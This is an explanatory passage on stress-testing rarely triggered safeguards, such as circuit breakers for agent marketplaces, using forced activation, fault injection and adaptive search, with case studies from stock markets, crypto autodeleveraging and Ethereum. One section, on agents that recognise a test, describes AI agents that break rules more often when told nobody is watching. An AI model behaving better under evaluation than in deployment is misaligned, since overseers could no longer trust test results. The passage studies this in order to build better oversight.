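Multiplying by η, as Wang and colleagues do, fails for a similar reason when a trigger requires hostile agents to work together. Among 1,000 agents, there are on average about 50 possible pairs of hostile agents if 1 per cent are hostile, but only about half a pair if 0.1 per cent are. A tenfold drop in the number of hostile agents therefore reduces the opportunities for collusion a hundredfold.

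Extreme-value extrapolation may be easier to transfer to language models, since it can use any continuous measure of how close a run came to the trigger, such as the largest loss in each run. The estimate then reflects any interaction and correlation in those runs, but it becomes unreliable if extrapolated too far. In the breaker example, 7.8 per cent of windows have at least three violations and 1.8 per cent have at least four. If each further violation reduced the share by the same factor, 0.40 per cent of windows would have at least five, close to the true 0.32 per cent. But the same method predicts at least eight violations in 46 windows per million, seven times the true 6.5.

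That error at least comes from a tail with a regular shape. The faulty update from the earlier example, which affects three windows in 1,000, would raise the true figure for eight violations to about 3,000 per million. A test of 100 windows would miss the update 74 per cent of the time, and a line fitted to the unaffected windows would not reflect it.

The reliability of a forecast also depends on whether the researcher is extrapolating to more runs or to more agents. Forecasting 10,000 runs of a ten-agent market from 100 runs resembles what Jones and colleagues did, because all the runs come from the same distribution. Forecasting a 1,000-agent market from a ten-agent one is different, because adding agents can change the distribution itself. In Flint and colleagues' experiments, for example, the word a population settled on depended on its size. A researcher could run markets of 10, 30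 and 100 agents to see whether the tail keeps its shape, and would have reason to distrust the forecast if it didn't.

A researcher could test any of these methods on a case with a known answer, as the iterative unalignment paper does, before relying on it for a population. The scripted agents, whose freeze rate is 0.32 per cent, are one such case. An estimator that fails on them shouldn't be relied on for rarer events.

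The samples can be as useful as the estimate. Eshra and colleagues kept the prompts and answers from each stage and found that in nearly all of GPT-5.4's longest answers, hidden reasoning had used the whole allowance, so the user received no text. A population study could likewise keep the runs that reached a breaker's threshold.

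## Stress scenarios that force the safeguard to act

Estimating how often a safeguard activates can take many runs or an elaborate sampling method. Finding out what it does when it activates can take much less work, because the researcher can put the simulation into a state that triggers the safeguard. This method, called forced activation, doesn't show how often the safeguard would act on its own, so researchers need another source for that figure.

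To test the breaker that freezes an agent after five violations in 50 rounds, a researcher can save a ten-agent simulation, set one agent's violation count to five and make two copies. The breaker works in one copy and is disconnected in the other, and both run for another 50 rounds. A hundred such pairs take 100,000 agent-rounds and produce 100 freezes. Ordinary runs would take about 1.55 million agent-rounds to produce as many.

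A test can also mix natural and dangerous starting states. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, train a model to predict the probability of failure from each starting state. A fixed share of the tests start from states drawn at their natural frequencies, and the rest start from states that the model rates as risky. The natural share protects against errors in the model by ensuring that no failure state is permanently excluded. Yang, Xu and colleagues also warn that scenarios built around one agent's failures often work poorly on another. If an operator switches to a different language model, the old starting states may no longer lead to the same problems.

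### Planting a fault and checking that it worked

Another way to force the safeguard to act is fault injection, which means starting the simulation normally and then causing a problem, for instance by disconnecting a tool, corrupting a message or adding an agent scripted to cheat.

*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) tested an assistant for an electricity network's control room, using a model of the Greek transmission grid. A language model chooses among nine approved tools, and each request goes through a control layer. This layer rejects unlisted tools and invalid requests, stops the language model after five steps, and holds any action with side effects until a human operator approves it.

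The benchmark has 118 tasks, and most of them don't test a given control. So when the team switched off a control, it ran only the tasks that test that control, three times each.

| Control switched off | Tasks | What happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| Check for invalid requests | 12 | 18 of 36 invalid requests reached execution |
| List of approved tools | 14 | All 9 requests for unlisted tools passed |
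| Human approval | 26 | All 45 actions that needed approval went ahead without it |
| Five-step limit | 26 | 33 of 78 runs exceeded the limit, one with 14 calls |

With every control on, the layer never ran an unlisted tool or an unapproved action, and never exceeded the step limit, in 1,416 runs with four language models. Choosing tasks that force the safeguard to act keeps rare effects from being hidden in an average. The nine requests for unlisted tools came from 42 runs. Three repetitions of the whole benchmark would have spread them over 354 runs and hardly changed average task success.

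The model asked for tools that weren't on the approved list, but those tools didn't exist, so the requests failed even with the list switched off. To test whether the list would block a real tool, the team added a harmless one to the system, left it off the list and never showed it to the model. A direct request for this tool failed with the list on and succeeded with it off.

The team also checked the records of each run for the planted fault, and did not count a run as a success if the records didn't show it. Otherwise, a run in which the fault failed to install would have looked like one in which the safeguard worked.

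The study's designers chose how many tasks would contain attacks, so the counts don't show how often a real control room would need each control. Mylonas and colleagues therefore say that their statistical bounds apply only to the benchmark. The test program also acted as the operator and approved what the model proposed, so the study shows that the system waits for approval, but not that a busy human would refuse a bad request.

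### Australian advice on testing multi-agent systems

In a report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues suggest that organisations test this human step by adding known errors to the approval queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. For errors taken from past activity, the organisation first gives reviewers enough time to establish the right answer, then compares this with what they catch under a normal workload.

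One proposal is to test the agents as a whole system, because agents that are safe individually can still fail together. Testing should begin in a closed environment with few agents and few permitted actions, and become more complex as confidence in the safeguards grows. Testers should inject faults wherever agents hand over work or use a shared service. Examples include missing agents, late replies, corrupted results and tools that contradict each other. The test then measures whether the system contains the fault, amplifies it or recovers.

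Recovery is especially important to test with circuit breakers, because a freeze removes an agent that others may depend on. *Hell or High Water* (2025) found that language-model agents could not reliably find a backup plan when a tool became unavailable, even though the error message included an instruction to try another tool. Among models with downloadable weights, larger ones did far better. Current models may cope better still, but a researcher should check this before assuming that the other agents in a marketplace will work around a frozen one.

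If agents from several organisations share a marketplace, no single organisation can test the whole system. Reid and colleagues suggest that the marketplace's rules should require joint tests in a shared environment. An organisation without access to such an environment can simulate the other parties' agents, but the result depends on its guesses about how those agents work. Forcing the safeguard to act does not close the wide gap between the test and real use, which Reid and colleagues acknowledge exists because current methods rely on simplified simulations.

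### Rehearsing a halt that had never happened

US stock markets rehearse their market-wide circuit breakers with the organisations that would carry out a halt. A 7 per cent (Level 1) or 13 per cent (Level 2) fall in the S&P 500 normally stops trading for 15 minutes. A 20 per cent fall (Level 3) closes the market for the rest of the day.

The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes drills that the operators of the shared market-data feeds ran four times a year. Each exchange had to join at least two a year. Trading firms could practise receiving the halt messages and taking part in the auctions that reopen trading.

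The Level 3 halt had never been used, and until 2019 the exchanges had not jointly tested how they would open the next day. While preparing for the first such test, in June 2019, they discovered that they planned to reopen in different ways. They also found that one data feed would have rejected the main exchanges' closing prices during a Level 3 halt.

The exchanges agreed to open as usual, with early trading where they offer it. They changed their rules and systems in March 2020, the month Level 1 halted trading four times, and tested the new procedure successfully that September. For about nine months after the problem was discovered, a 20 per cent fall could still have led the exchanges to reopen inconsistently.

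A small simulation of an agent marketplace can include the same kind of drill. The researcher trips the breaker and checks that every agent receives the message, that half-finished jobs end in a known state and that trading restarts properly. These checks require one activation and no statistics. The drill can't show whether a halt would calm a real market, because nobody in it stands to lose money.

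### Searching for the likeliest failure

Drills and planted faults test only the problems that someone has thought of. Adaptive stress testing uses a learning program to search for the sequence of events most likely to end in failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close.

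The learning program controls the simulation's random events, in this case the pilots' manoeuvres. It receives a reward if the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. If they don't, it receives a penalty equal to their closest distance. At each step, its reward also includes the logarithm of the probability of the event it chose. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most probable path to a near-collision earns the highest total reward.

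The program doesn't need access to the inner workings of ACAS X. It chooses a seed for each step and can return to an earlier point by replaying the same seeds.

The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft. It is unclear whether near-collisions were impossible in the other 82 or the search missed them. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, plain Monte Carlo found no near-collisions.

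With three aircraft, the search found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. In some of these, all three aircraft received the same instruction and flew towards each other without gaining vertical separation. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and each aircraft had received conflicting messages from the other two. The developers already knew of this problem, but a test with two aircraft could never have revealed it. A test that forces a safeguard for agents to act likewise needs enough agents for the relevant interactions to occur.

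Lee and colleagues also ran two simulators on the same seeds and searched for cases where only one system failed. From 2,700 encounters, they found 28 paths on which only ACAS X had a near-collision and 39 on which only its predecessor did. The same method would suit a circuit breaker, with the breaker in only one simulator. The program would search for cases where the breaker makes things worse, perhaps by freezing the only agent able to repair a fault.

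This comparison also helps with a weakness of the basic method. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) note that the method tends to find unavoidable failures and to repeat the same types. They added knowledge about driving to the search and found a wider range of failures. An unavoidable failure provides little information about a safeguard, because it happens with or without the safeguard.

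Searches can take a lot of compute when each step calls a language model. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer, 2021) reduces the compute needed by looking for failures in a simple simulator before using a detailed one. A researcher could search with scripted agents first, then try the dangerous sequences on language models.

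The probability of the most likely failure path is a poor guide to how often failure happens. In the breaker example, that path is five violations in the first five rounds, because every honest round would make the path less probable. Its probability is 0.02^5, or about one in 312 million. The probability of a freeze is 0.32 per cent, a million times higher, because there are so many other ways to reach five violations. Koren and Corso (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, point out that no other failure can be more likely than the one found, but this limits the probability of each path separately, not the sum over all paths.

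Counting the failures a search finds doesn't show how often they occur either. *CART* (2026), which searches for failures in language models, explains that the share of tests devoted to each type of failure reflects what the search targeted and does not estimate how common that type is in real use.

### Working back from the failure

All of these tests start with a cause. Reverse stress testing starts with a bad outcome and asks what could produce it.

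The European Central Bank (ECB) used this method in 2026 to examine geopolitical risk. It asked each bank to design a scenario that would lower its main capital ratio by three percentage points. In the ECB's ordinary stress tests, all banks face the same scenario and the main result is how much capital they lose. In this test the loss was fixed, and the ECB wanted to see how well the banks understood what could cause it.

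According to the Austrian regulator FMA's *ECB publishes 2026 Stress Test on Geopolitical Risks results*, 110 banks took part and most produced meaningful scenarios, although the ECB saw room for improvement. Pielichata (2026), in *Crisis?*, is more critical, reporting that some banks focused mainly on tariffs and that the exercise missed a crisis over a shipping strait. People can start from the outcome and still think mostly about familiar causes.

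For a safeguard, the most useful outcome to start from is serious harm *without* an activation. Suppose ten agents each commit four violations in every 50 rounds. The marketplace then has 40 violations per window instead of the usual ten, but the five-violation breaker never trips because no agent reaches five. Forced activation can't reveal this gap because it begins by meeting the trigger. Working backwards from the harm finds the gap quickly and suggests a remedy. The breaker that stops all trading when violations reach 4 per cent of agent-rounds would trip, since the rate here is 8 per cent.

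### Joining the effect to a probability

To estimate the benefit of a safeguard in normal operation, the researcher multiplies its effect per activation by the expected number of activations. If the trigger can be met in several ways, the researcher does this calculation separately for each one.

In the breaker example, the breaker can freeze an agent by chance or because of the faulty update, which affects three windows in 1,000 and makes the agent break the rule in every round of those windows. Suppose each agent does one job per round, a freeze lasts 50 rounds and a fault lasts one window. Freezing an ordinary agent prevents one violation and blocks 49 honest jobs. A faulty agent trips the breaker in its fifth round, so the freeze prevents the remaining 45 violations and blocks only the five or so honest jobs the agent would have done after the fault ended.

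| Cause of the freeze | Freezes per run | Violations prevented per freeze | Honest jobs lost per freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.32 | 1 | 49 |
| Faulty update | 0.30 | 45 | 5 |

Forced activation would measure the values in the last two columns. The frequencies are for a run of ten agents and 500 rounds. Multiplying each of those columns by the frequencies and adding up the results gives about 14 violations prevented and 17 honest jobs lost per run. Leaving aside any deterrent effect, the breaker is therefore worth having if a violation does more damage than the loss of about 1.2 honest jobs.

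A researcher who forced only faulty agents over the threshold would conclude that the breaker is excellent, because it prevents nine violations for each job lost. With only ordinary agents, it loses 49 jobs for each violation it prevents. Both measurements are correct, but neither describes how the breaker performs in the marketplace.

Importance sampling or splitting can estimate the 0.32 frequency, but the rate of faulty updates has to come from records of real updates. If faulty updates affect one window in 1,000 instead of three, the breaker prevents only about five violations per run and still loses 16 jobs. It would then be worth using only if a violation does at least as much damage as losing 3.4 jobs.

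More forced tests would not settle that question. The relative error in the product of two independent estimates is roughly the square root of the sum of their squared relative errors. If the frequency is uncertain by 50 per cent and the effect by 10 per cent, the product is uncertain by 51 per cent. Even a perfect measurement of the effect would only reduce this to 50 per cent.

If the researcher doesn't know how often the rare conditions occur, they can still calculate how often the safeguard would have to activate to justify its cost. The operator may be able to judge whether that frequency is plausible.

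### Why a lower threshold is a different test

It is tempting to produce more activations by lowering the threshold. This changes which agents the breaker freezes, as the same example shows.

| Violations needed for a freeze | Windows with a freeze | Freezes caused by faulty updates | Violations prevented per freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.1% | 4% | 2.7 |
| 4 | 2.1% | 14% | 7.5 |
| 5 (original) | 0.62% | 48% | 22 |

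With a threshold of three, the breaker acts 13 times as often but mostly freezes ordinary agents that had bad luck. Each freeze prevents only about an eighth as many violations as at the original threshold, so the test would greatly understate how useful each activation is in the original design. Agents that can adapt may also behave differently when freezes are common.

Tests with a lower threshold can still check the mechanics, such as whether a frozen agent stops and whether it can return afterwards. Testing several thresholds can also show how the effect changes as the threshold approaches its original setting, but the trend may not continue. In this example, the effect nearly triples with each step in the table, then rises only to about 38 at a threshold of six, because by then most of the frozen agents are faulty.

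### Starting states that would never arise

Setting an agent's violation count to five keeps the original threshold but gives the agent a count that doesn't match its past. The agent has no memory of breaking a rule, and none of the other agents have reacted to its behaviour. A language model that reads its own history may respond to a freeze quite differently when that history contains no violations. Lee and colleagues had a similar doubt about one of their near-collisions, because it was unclear how the aircraft could have reached their starting positions.

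Splitting can supply more natural starting states, because each freeze it produces follows from earlier events in the simulation. The researcher can save these states and reuse them to test what a freeze does, but will need to replace them if the agents or the rules change much, for the reason Yang and colleagues give.

Artificial states remain useful when even splitting can't reach the trigger, or when the question is whether the safeguard works at all. The researcher can check how much the artificial history matters by comparing the safeguard's effect in forced activations with its effect in a few natural ones. If the two differ widely, the forced result shouldn't go into a calculation like the one above.

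### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may also realise it is being tested if it sees an unexplained violation record or an oddly convenient fault. Reid and colleagues describe a check for this, which they call a honeypot evaluation. The tester changes only the part of the agent's instructions about monitoring, for example telling it that it is being evaluated, that it is in real use or that nobody is watching. If the agent's behaviour changes, the test results may not carry over to deployment.

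Such a comparison can use fairly few jobs. If agents break a rule in 2 per cent of jobs when told that nobody is watching and in 0.5 per cent when told that they are being evaluated, about 870 jobs in each condition give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Finding no difference is less informative, because agents may not believe what they are told or may rely on other clues about whether they are being watched.

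How much this matters depends on the safeguard. A list of approved tools blocks an unlisted tool whatever the agent believes, and Mylonas and colleagues could test theirs with a tool the model never saw. A fine works only if agents change their behaviour, so agents that behave well during tests can make it look more effective than it is. Even a freeze can look too effective if agents that would normally pass their work to an accomplice don't do so in a test.

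### What to report about a forced test

A report of a forced-activation test should give enough detail for readers to separate the safeguard's effect from the way the researcher produced the activation:

- how the run came to meet the trigger, and whether the threshold was the one used in deployment
- how many runs were meant to activate the safeguard, how many did, and how the researcher confirmed that any planted fault was present
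- what happened in the same scenario with the safeguard off, including harm that the safeguard itself caused
- how long the simulation continued after the activation, and whether the system recovered
- which agents took part, whether they could adapt, what they knew about the test, and whether their behaviour changed when the instructions about monitoring changed
- which ways of reaching the trigger the test covered, and which known ones it left out
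- the estimated frequency of each of those ways in deployment, with its source and uncertainty, or a plain statement that no estimate exists

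## What happened when rarely used safeguards activated in deployed systems

Since 2020, rarely used safeguards have activated on stock exchanges, crypto exchanges and the Ethereum network. Operators of real systems may wait decades for an activation, while researchers can trip a simulated circuit breaker at any time, but a real activation lets operators see how people behave when their own money is at stake.

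### Five days of trading halts in three decades

US exchanges adopted market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, a year after the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 22.6 per cent in one day. They set the thresholds in points, so as the index rose, a smaller percentage fall could trip the breakers. In January 1997 the exchanges raised the lower threshold to 350 points, which was then about 5.4 per cent of the index. By 27 October 1997, when a breaker first tripped, 350 points was only 4.54 per cent of the index.

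Trading stopped for 30 minutes. When it resumed, the Dow fell another 200 points in 24 minutes, and a second circuit breaker closed the market for the day. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, later noted that the index had fallen as far on 11 earlier days since 1945. They saw little evidence of a shortage of buyers that would have justified a halt.

After one day's unwelcome halt, the exchanges raised the breakers' thresholds to 10, 20 and 30 per cent. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the Dow fell about 9 per cent and rebounded within minutes, without reaching the lowest threshold. That single near miss led the exchanges to lower the thresholds in 2012 to their current levels, which are falls of 7, 13 and 20 per cent in the S&P 500.

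The 7 per cent breaker tripped four times in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread.

| Date | Halt began | Day's lowest point | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 | −9.83% | −5.2% |

Three of the halts began within six minutes of the 9:30 open. On 16 March, most S&P 500 stocks had not yet had their opening auction when the halt began.

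Several practical problems emerged during these halts. More than 9,000 stocks stopped trading promptly, but the futures exchange CME had to halt its contracts by hand. That took about a minute each time, during which traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that came in after the halts. Despite regular drills, firms were at first unsure how the exchanges' rules for orders and auctions differed. CME later changed its rules so that futures reopen five minutes before stocks.

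### Whether the halts calmed the market

The MWCB Working Group, which the exchanges formed after the SEC asked for a study, concluded that the halts appeared to calm volatility "without causing harm". Price quotes fluctuated less after trading resumed, and every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes after each halt ended. The opening and reopening auctions together were about as large as opening auctions in January.

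The group concluded that quote volatility settled at January levels, but its detailed results show this mainly for exchange-traded products. Other stocks settled at the higher level typical of that spring's volatile days.

The World Federation of Exchanges also reports favourable results in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*. After market-wide halts, returns stabilised, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative. But firms that stand ready to buy and sell were more reluctant to do so than after halts in single stocks. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices increased immediately after reopening, although purchases of hard-hit stocks recovered. It concluded that the halts helped overall.

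The federation represents exchanges, and the working group consisted of exchanges, the brokers' regulator FINRA and advisers from large trading firms. Their stake in the system is a reason for some caution, but the lack of a comparison group is a bigger problem. Halts begin when volatility is extreme, and extreme volatility tends to subside, so it might have fallen just as much if trading had continued.

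Testing this would require similar days without a halt. Between the introduction of the current thresholds and the working group's report in 2021, the S&P 500 fell 7 per cent on only four days, and the breaker tripped on all of them. The market recovered from the flash crash with only a five-second pause in one futures contract, but that crash had a different cause from the pandemic sell-off, so it can't show what would have happened in March 2020 without a halt.

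The federation compared stocks at the bottom of the S&P 500 with those just outside it and found no significant difference. This comparison helps show whether index membership matters, but it cannot isolate the effect of the halts because they stopped trading in both groups.

Circuit breakers on individual stocks trip more often than market-wide ones and allow better comparisons. *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange* (2014) compared suspensions followed by auctions of different lengths, where the lengths varied for reasons unrelated to market conditions. Fortune's *Shut down! Why the world’s stock markets kept going quiet last week* describes a European regulator's study of 10,000 instruments, which found lower volatility after halts but a wider gap between buying and selling prices. Moise (2023) found that US single-stock breakers interfered with trading and fragmented the market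 during the COVID-19 crisis. It also describes earlier research as conflicting, and whether these breakers help remains unsettled despite their more frequent activation.

### Whether traders rush to beat a halt

A circuit breaker may affect the market before it trips. According to the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy, traders may sell sooner to avoid being locked in, or hold back to avoid triggering the halt. Economists call the early selling a magnet effect because the threshold seems to pull prices towards it.

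*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market with and without a circuit breaker. Comparing the two isolates the breaker's effect, as MIT Sloan explains. In the model, volatility rises sharply as the market nears the threshold for a halt, which makes a halt more likely. The paper reports that market data support these predictions.

The working group found no evidence of a magnet effect at 7 or 13 per cent. The index fell 6.07 per cent on 11 March 2020 before turning back, and its fall on 16 March stopped short of 13 per cent. The group also points out that prices kept falling after the halts, which suggests that they were not drawn to 7 per cent in particular. This argument is weak, because a magnet effect concerns how fast people sell before a halt.

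The federation's evidence, which is more direct, shows that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts. But there was little time to observe them during normal trading hours, because the index crossed the threshold one second after the open on 16 March and within six minutes on two other days. It approached the threshold gradually only on 18 March, over about two hours.

China's experience was much worse. In January 2016 its exchanges introduced a circuit breaker that suspended trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. It halted trading on 4 and 7 January, and the authorities scrapped it within days. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed price adjustment and added to volatility. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers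 and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied a small group of stocks that hit their daily price ceilings during a market collapse. By one measure, the pull of prices towards the ceiling was six times as strong when the index was within 3 per cent of the market-wide threshold.

Traders' expectations may explain the difference between China and the United States. In China, the threshold for closing the market for the day was only two percentage points beyond the threshold for a short pause. The US breakers of 1997 had a similar design, and the working group reports a widespread view that the narrow gap and the threat of closure may have added to the selling after the first halt. By 2020, a US trader who failed to sell before the first threshold had to wait 15 minutes, and the threshold for closure was still 13 percentage points away.

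The working group drew no conclusion about a magnet effect near a 20 per cent fall, which now closes the US market for the day, because it had no data. The reassuring results from March 2020 therefore concern only the circuit breaker's mildest action, not the closure that traders have most reason to fear.

### Why four halts are not four independent trials

US exchanges adopted market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, and by the end of March 2020 the breakers had halted trading on five of about 7,900 trading days. Four of those five days fell within eight consecutive trading days in March 2020. If halts occurred independently at the overall rate, the chance of such a cluster anywhere in the whole period would be below one in ten million, so the March 2020 halts plainly had a common cause.

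The four halts all happened during the pandemic, so they may not be independent evidence that halts do no harm. Even if all four were harmless, the 95 per cent upper bound on the share of halts that do harm would be 53 per cent if they were independent trials, and 95 per cent if the pandemic made them in effect a single trial. If the effects of any two halts had a correlation of 0.5, the four would be about as informative as 1.6 independent halts.

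The later halts may also have differed from the first because people had learned from it. Stocks reopened fastest on 18 March. The working group suggests that traders had gained experience, but also notes that every stock was already trading that day and that prices fell gradually. Four halts are too few to separate these explanations.

Including other countries adds more halts, but they are not very independent of one another. *The magnet effect of price limits* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers nine market-wide halts from six countries, all in March 2020. Single-stock circuit breakers also cluster. Fortune reports that London's largest companies had 154 trading halts in four days that month, compared with 119 in all of 2019.

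### Closing winners' positions to cover others' losses

Autodeleveraging is a last-resort safeguard that crypto exchanges use for perpetual futures. These contracts have no expiry date and let traders make bets much larger than their deposits. For example, a trader deposits $1,000 and bets $10,000 that a coin's price will rise. The exchange intends to close the bet if the price falls 9 per cent, while $100 of the deposit remains. In a crash, the price may fall 12 per cent before the exchange finds a buyer. The loss is then $1,200, so $200 has to come from somewhere other than the trader's deposit.

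When a trader's losses exceed their collateral, the exchange normally covers the shortfall from its insurance fund. If the fund runs out, the exchange closes profitable bets on the other side of the market until it can meet its obligations. Most exchanges start with the accounts that have the highest profit multiplied by leverage (the size of the bet relative to the trader's own money).

*Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2026) reports that the exchange Hyperliquid used autodeleveraging more than 40 times in about ten minutes on 10 October 2025, closing positions worth $2.1 billion. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (Chitra, Thogiti and colleagues, 2026) gives $2.1 billion as the total for all liquidations in the episode, so the figure may include positions that the exchange closed by ordinary means.

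Hyperliquid's log contains 34,983 individual closures, which Chitra and colleagues group into roughly 16 rounds, so the number of activations depends on whether one counts closures or rounds. They explain that the designers expected a single round to restore solvency. A test that ended after the first round would have missed the repeated use that made this episode unusual. But all the rounds come from the same 12 minutes, so they are limited evidence of how the rule performs in other crashes.

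Chitra estimates that the rule took between $45.0 million and $51.7 million more from profitable traders than it needed to cover the shortfall. Chitra, who works at the risk-modelling firm Gauntlet and proposes alternative rules in the paper, has a professional interest in better ones. The estimate also depends on how the amount taken is defined. An earlier version of the paper counted reductions in traders' whole equity, including their deposits. After public criticism, Chitra counted only profits and revised the amounts. A related calculation based on equity still gives about $653.6 million.

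Campbell, Hey and colleagues (2026) argue in *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* that closing a profitable position does not necessarily cost its owner money, because a trader whose position is closed at a fair price keeps the profit made so far. They cite an analysis showing that many traders who had bet on falling prices had their positions closed near the market's low and would have made less by keeping them open. Outcomes differed between rounds, however. Campbell and colleagues do criticise the rule for tending to close accounts completely with little regard to their leverage, which left the exchange exposed to more risk than necessary.

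Chitra asks whether the rule took more profit than it had to, while Campbell and colleagues ask how much risk remained afterwards. Hyperliquid publishes enough data for both calculations. Binance also used autodeleveraging that day but doesn't publish account-level data, so outsiders can't check its decisions in the same way.

Chitra and colleagues calculate that a better algorithm would have reduced the excess to $3 million. They replayed recorded data, which can't fully show how traders would have responded to a different rule or how the algorithm would perform in another crash. The longer-term harm is even harder to establish. By the end of November, the value of open positions on Hyperliquid was nearly 50 per cent lower, while Binance had recovered. Some traders blamed the aggressive closures, but comparing two exchanges after one event can't rule out other causes.

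An operator may also decide not to use a last-resort safeguard. When nickel prices soared in March 2022, the London Metal Exchange did not invoke formal rules for sharing losses. According to Campbell and colleagues, it instead suspended trading and cancelled completed trades, which led to legal challenges and lasting damage to confidence. A simulation that always runs the safeguard as written leaves out this possibility.

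### Why a larger exchange makes the problem worse

Moral hazard means taking more risk because someone else will bear the loss. With autodeleveraging, losing traders and the exchange can both take more risk because profitable traders cover part of the cost. Chitra proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, this problem grows with the number of participants.

The proof compares the largest profit on the exchange with the total shortfall. The shortfall grows roughly in proportion to the number of traders, but the largest profit usually grows much more slowly. Suppose profits average $1,000 and follow an exponential distribution, in which large profits become steadily rarer, and each trader adds $100 to the shortfall:

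| Traders | Largest profit, on average | Total shortfall | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $5,200 | $10,000 | 52% |
| 10,000 | $9,800 | $1,000,000 | 1% |

As the ratio approaches zero, the most successful trader is no longer guaranteed to keep any fixed share of the profit. Chitra concludes that exchanges cannot solve the problem by growing, because autodeleveraging must become either more frequent or more severe for top traders. The result would not hold if the largest profits grew as fast as the exchange. It also concerns only the incentive to take risks, and does not show that traders on larger exchanges take more risks.

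A simulation with 100 accounts could therefore underestimate how heavily the rule falls on the most profitable trader, even if it activates many times.

### Slashing on Ethereum

Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared record of transactions that thousands of computers maintain. Its validators each deposit a stake, typically 32 ETH (Ethereum's currency), and vote on which blocks of transactions to add. If a validator contradicts itself, for instance by voting for two versions of the same block, the network slashes it, taking part of its stake and forcing it to leave.

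*Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* (2023) counted 248 slashings from the launch of the staking system to 15 May 2023. By June 2026 the total was 573, in 151 events, according to Rated Network's *Slashings*. The largest event involved 77 validators. Three operators account for 257 of the slashings, and one of them, Ankr, ran most of the roughly 40 validators slashed together in September 2025. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing* reports that one of those validators lost 0.3 ETH, then worth about $1,300.

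The much larger penalty for simultaneous faults has never had a serious test. It depends on how much stake the network slashes in the 18 days before and after a validator's own slashing:

*penalty = the smaller of B and 3 × S × B / T*

One of Ethereum's penalties for slashed validators grows with the share of the network's total stake that is slashed in the same period. A validator loses its whole stake if a third of the network's stake is slashed at about the same time, but this penalty takes almost nothing after an isolated mistake. eth2book's *Slashing*, a chapter in a technical guide to Ethereum, reports no case in which this penalty exceeded zero.

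In May 2023 there were about 560,000 validators. If each had staked 32 ETH, slashing 77 of them together would have given each of the 77 a penalty of 0.013 ETH, which the version of the rule that eth2book describes rounds down to zero. Even if all 573 slashings had happened within the same few weeks, the penalty would have been only 0.10 ETH. A penalty of 1 ETH would have required about 5,800 slashings in that period.

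Ethereum's hundreds of slashings provide almost no evidence about the part of the rule intended for a mass attack, and only weak evidence about deterrence. According to eth2book, all but one appear to have resulted from operators running the same validator on two machines, perhaps to avoid downtime. The exception was an attack on a service that supplies blocks. The risk of losing their stake may have deterred potential attackers, or there may have been few of them to begin with. We can't tell which, because there is no equivalent network without slashing to compare.

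*Supporting decentralized staking through more anti-correlation incentives* argues that penalties confined to exceptional attacks may not be enough to make operators spread out their equipment. It proposes also penalising simultaneous failures in everyday voting, which are already common. In one analysis, pairs of validators with the same operator briefly lapsed together 14.9 million times, compared with 8.4 million in a matched comparison of unrelated validators. Applied to past data, the proposed penalty reduced the advantage of large operators over small ones only from about 1.4-fold to 1.3-fold. But past data can't show whether the penalty would have led operators to spread out their equipment, which is its purpose.

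### An emergency penalty that ended too soon to test

Ethereum has another safeguard, the inactivity leak, for when many validators go offline. Blocks become final, meaning practically irreversible, once validators with two thirds of the stake have voted for them, so blocks stop becoming final if more than a third of the stake is offline. If this lasts more than four epochs of about 6.4 minutes each, the leak begins. According to eth2book's *Inactivity leak*, it gradually reduces the stakes of absent validators until those still voting hold two thirds of what remains.

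The leak first activated on the main network on 12 May 2023, after a software fault left many validators unable to vote. A similar failure the day before had lasted four epochs, just too short to trigger it. This time the network went nine epochs (a little under an hour) without finality. *Mainnet postmortems*, by the team behind Prysm, one of the affected programs, estimates that validators lost 28 ETH in total to the leak and concludes that the penalties "work in Mainnet".

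The network did apply the leak's penalties, but a validator that was offline throughout lost only about 0.00009 of its 32 ETH. The leak needs about 18 days to reduce an absent validator's stake by 39 per cent, so it can't have restored the two-thirds majority within an hour. The network recovered because enough validators came back or kept running, some of them on software that ignored the votes causing the overload. The incident confirmed that the trigger worked, but it didn't test whether the leak could restore a majority.

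The fault had not caused the same trouble on Ethereum's test networks. Prysm's developers say those networks were not representative, although the one they mention had 457,000 validators, not far below the main network's 560,000. In December 2025, another fault in Prysm's software caused the main network to miss 18.5 per cent of its blocks over 42 epochs. That software had run on test networks for a month without triggering the fault, which required a large network with many validators out of sync. Participation stayed at 75 per cent or more, so the inactivity leak did not activate.

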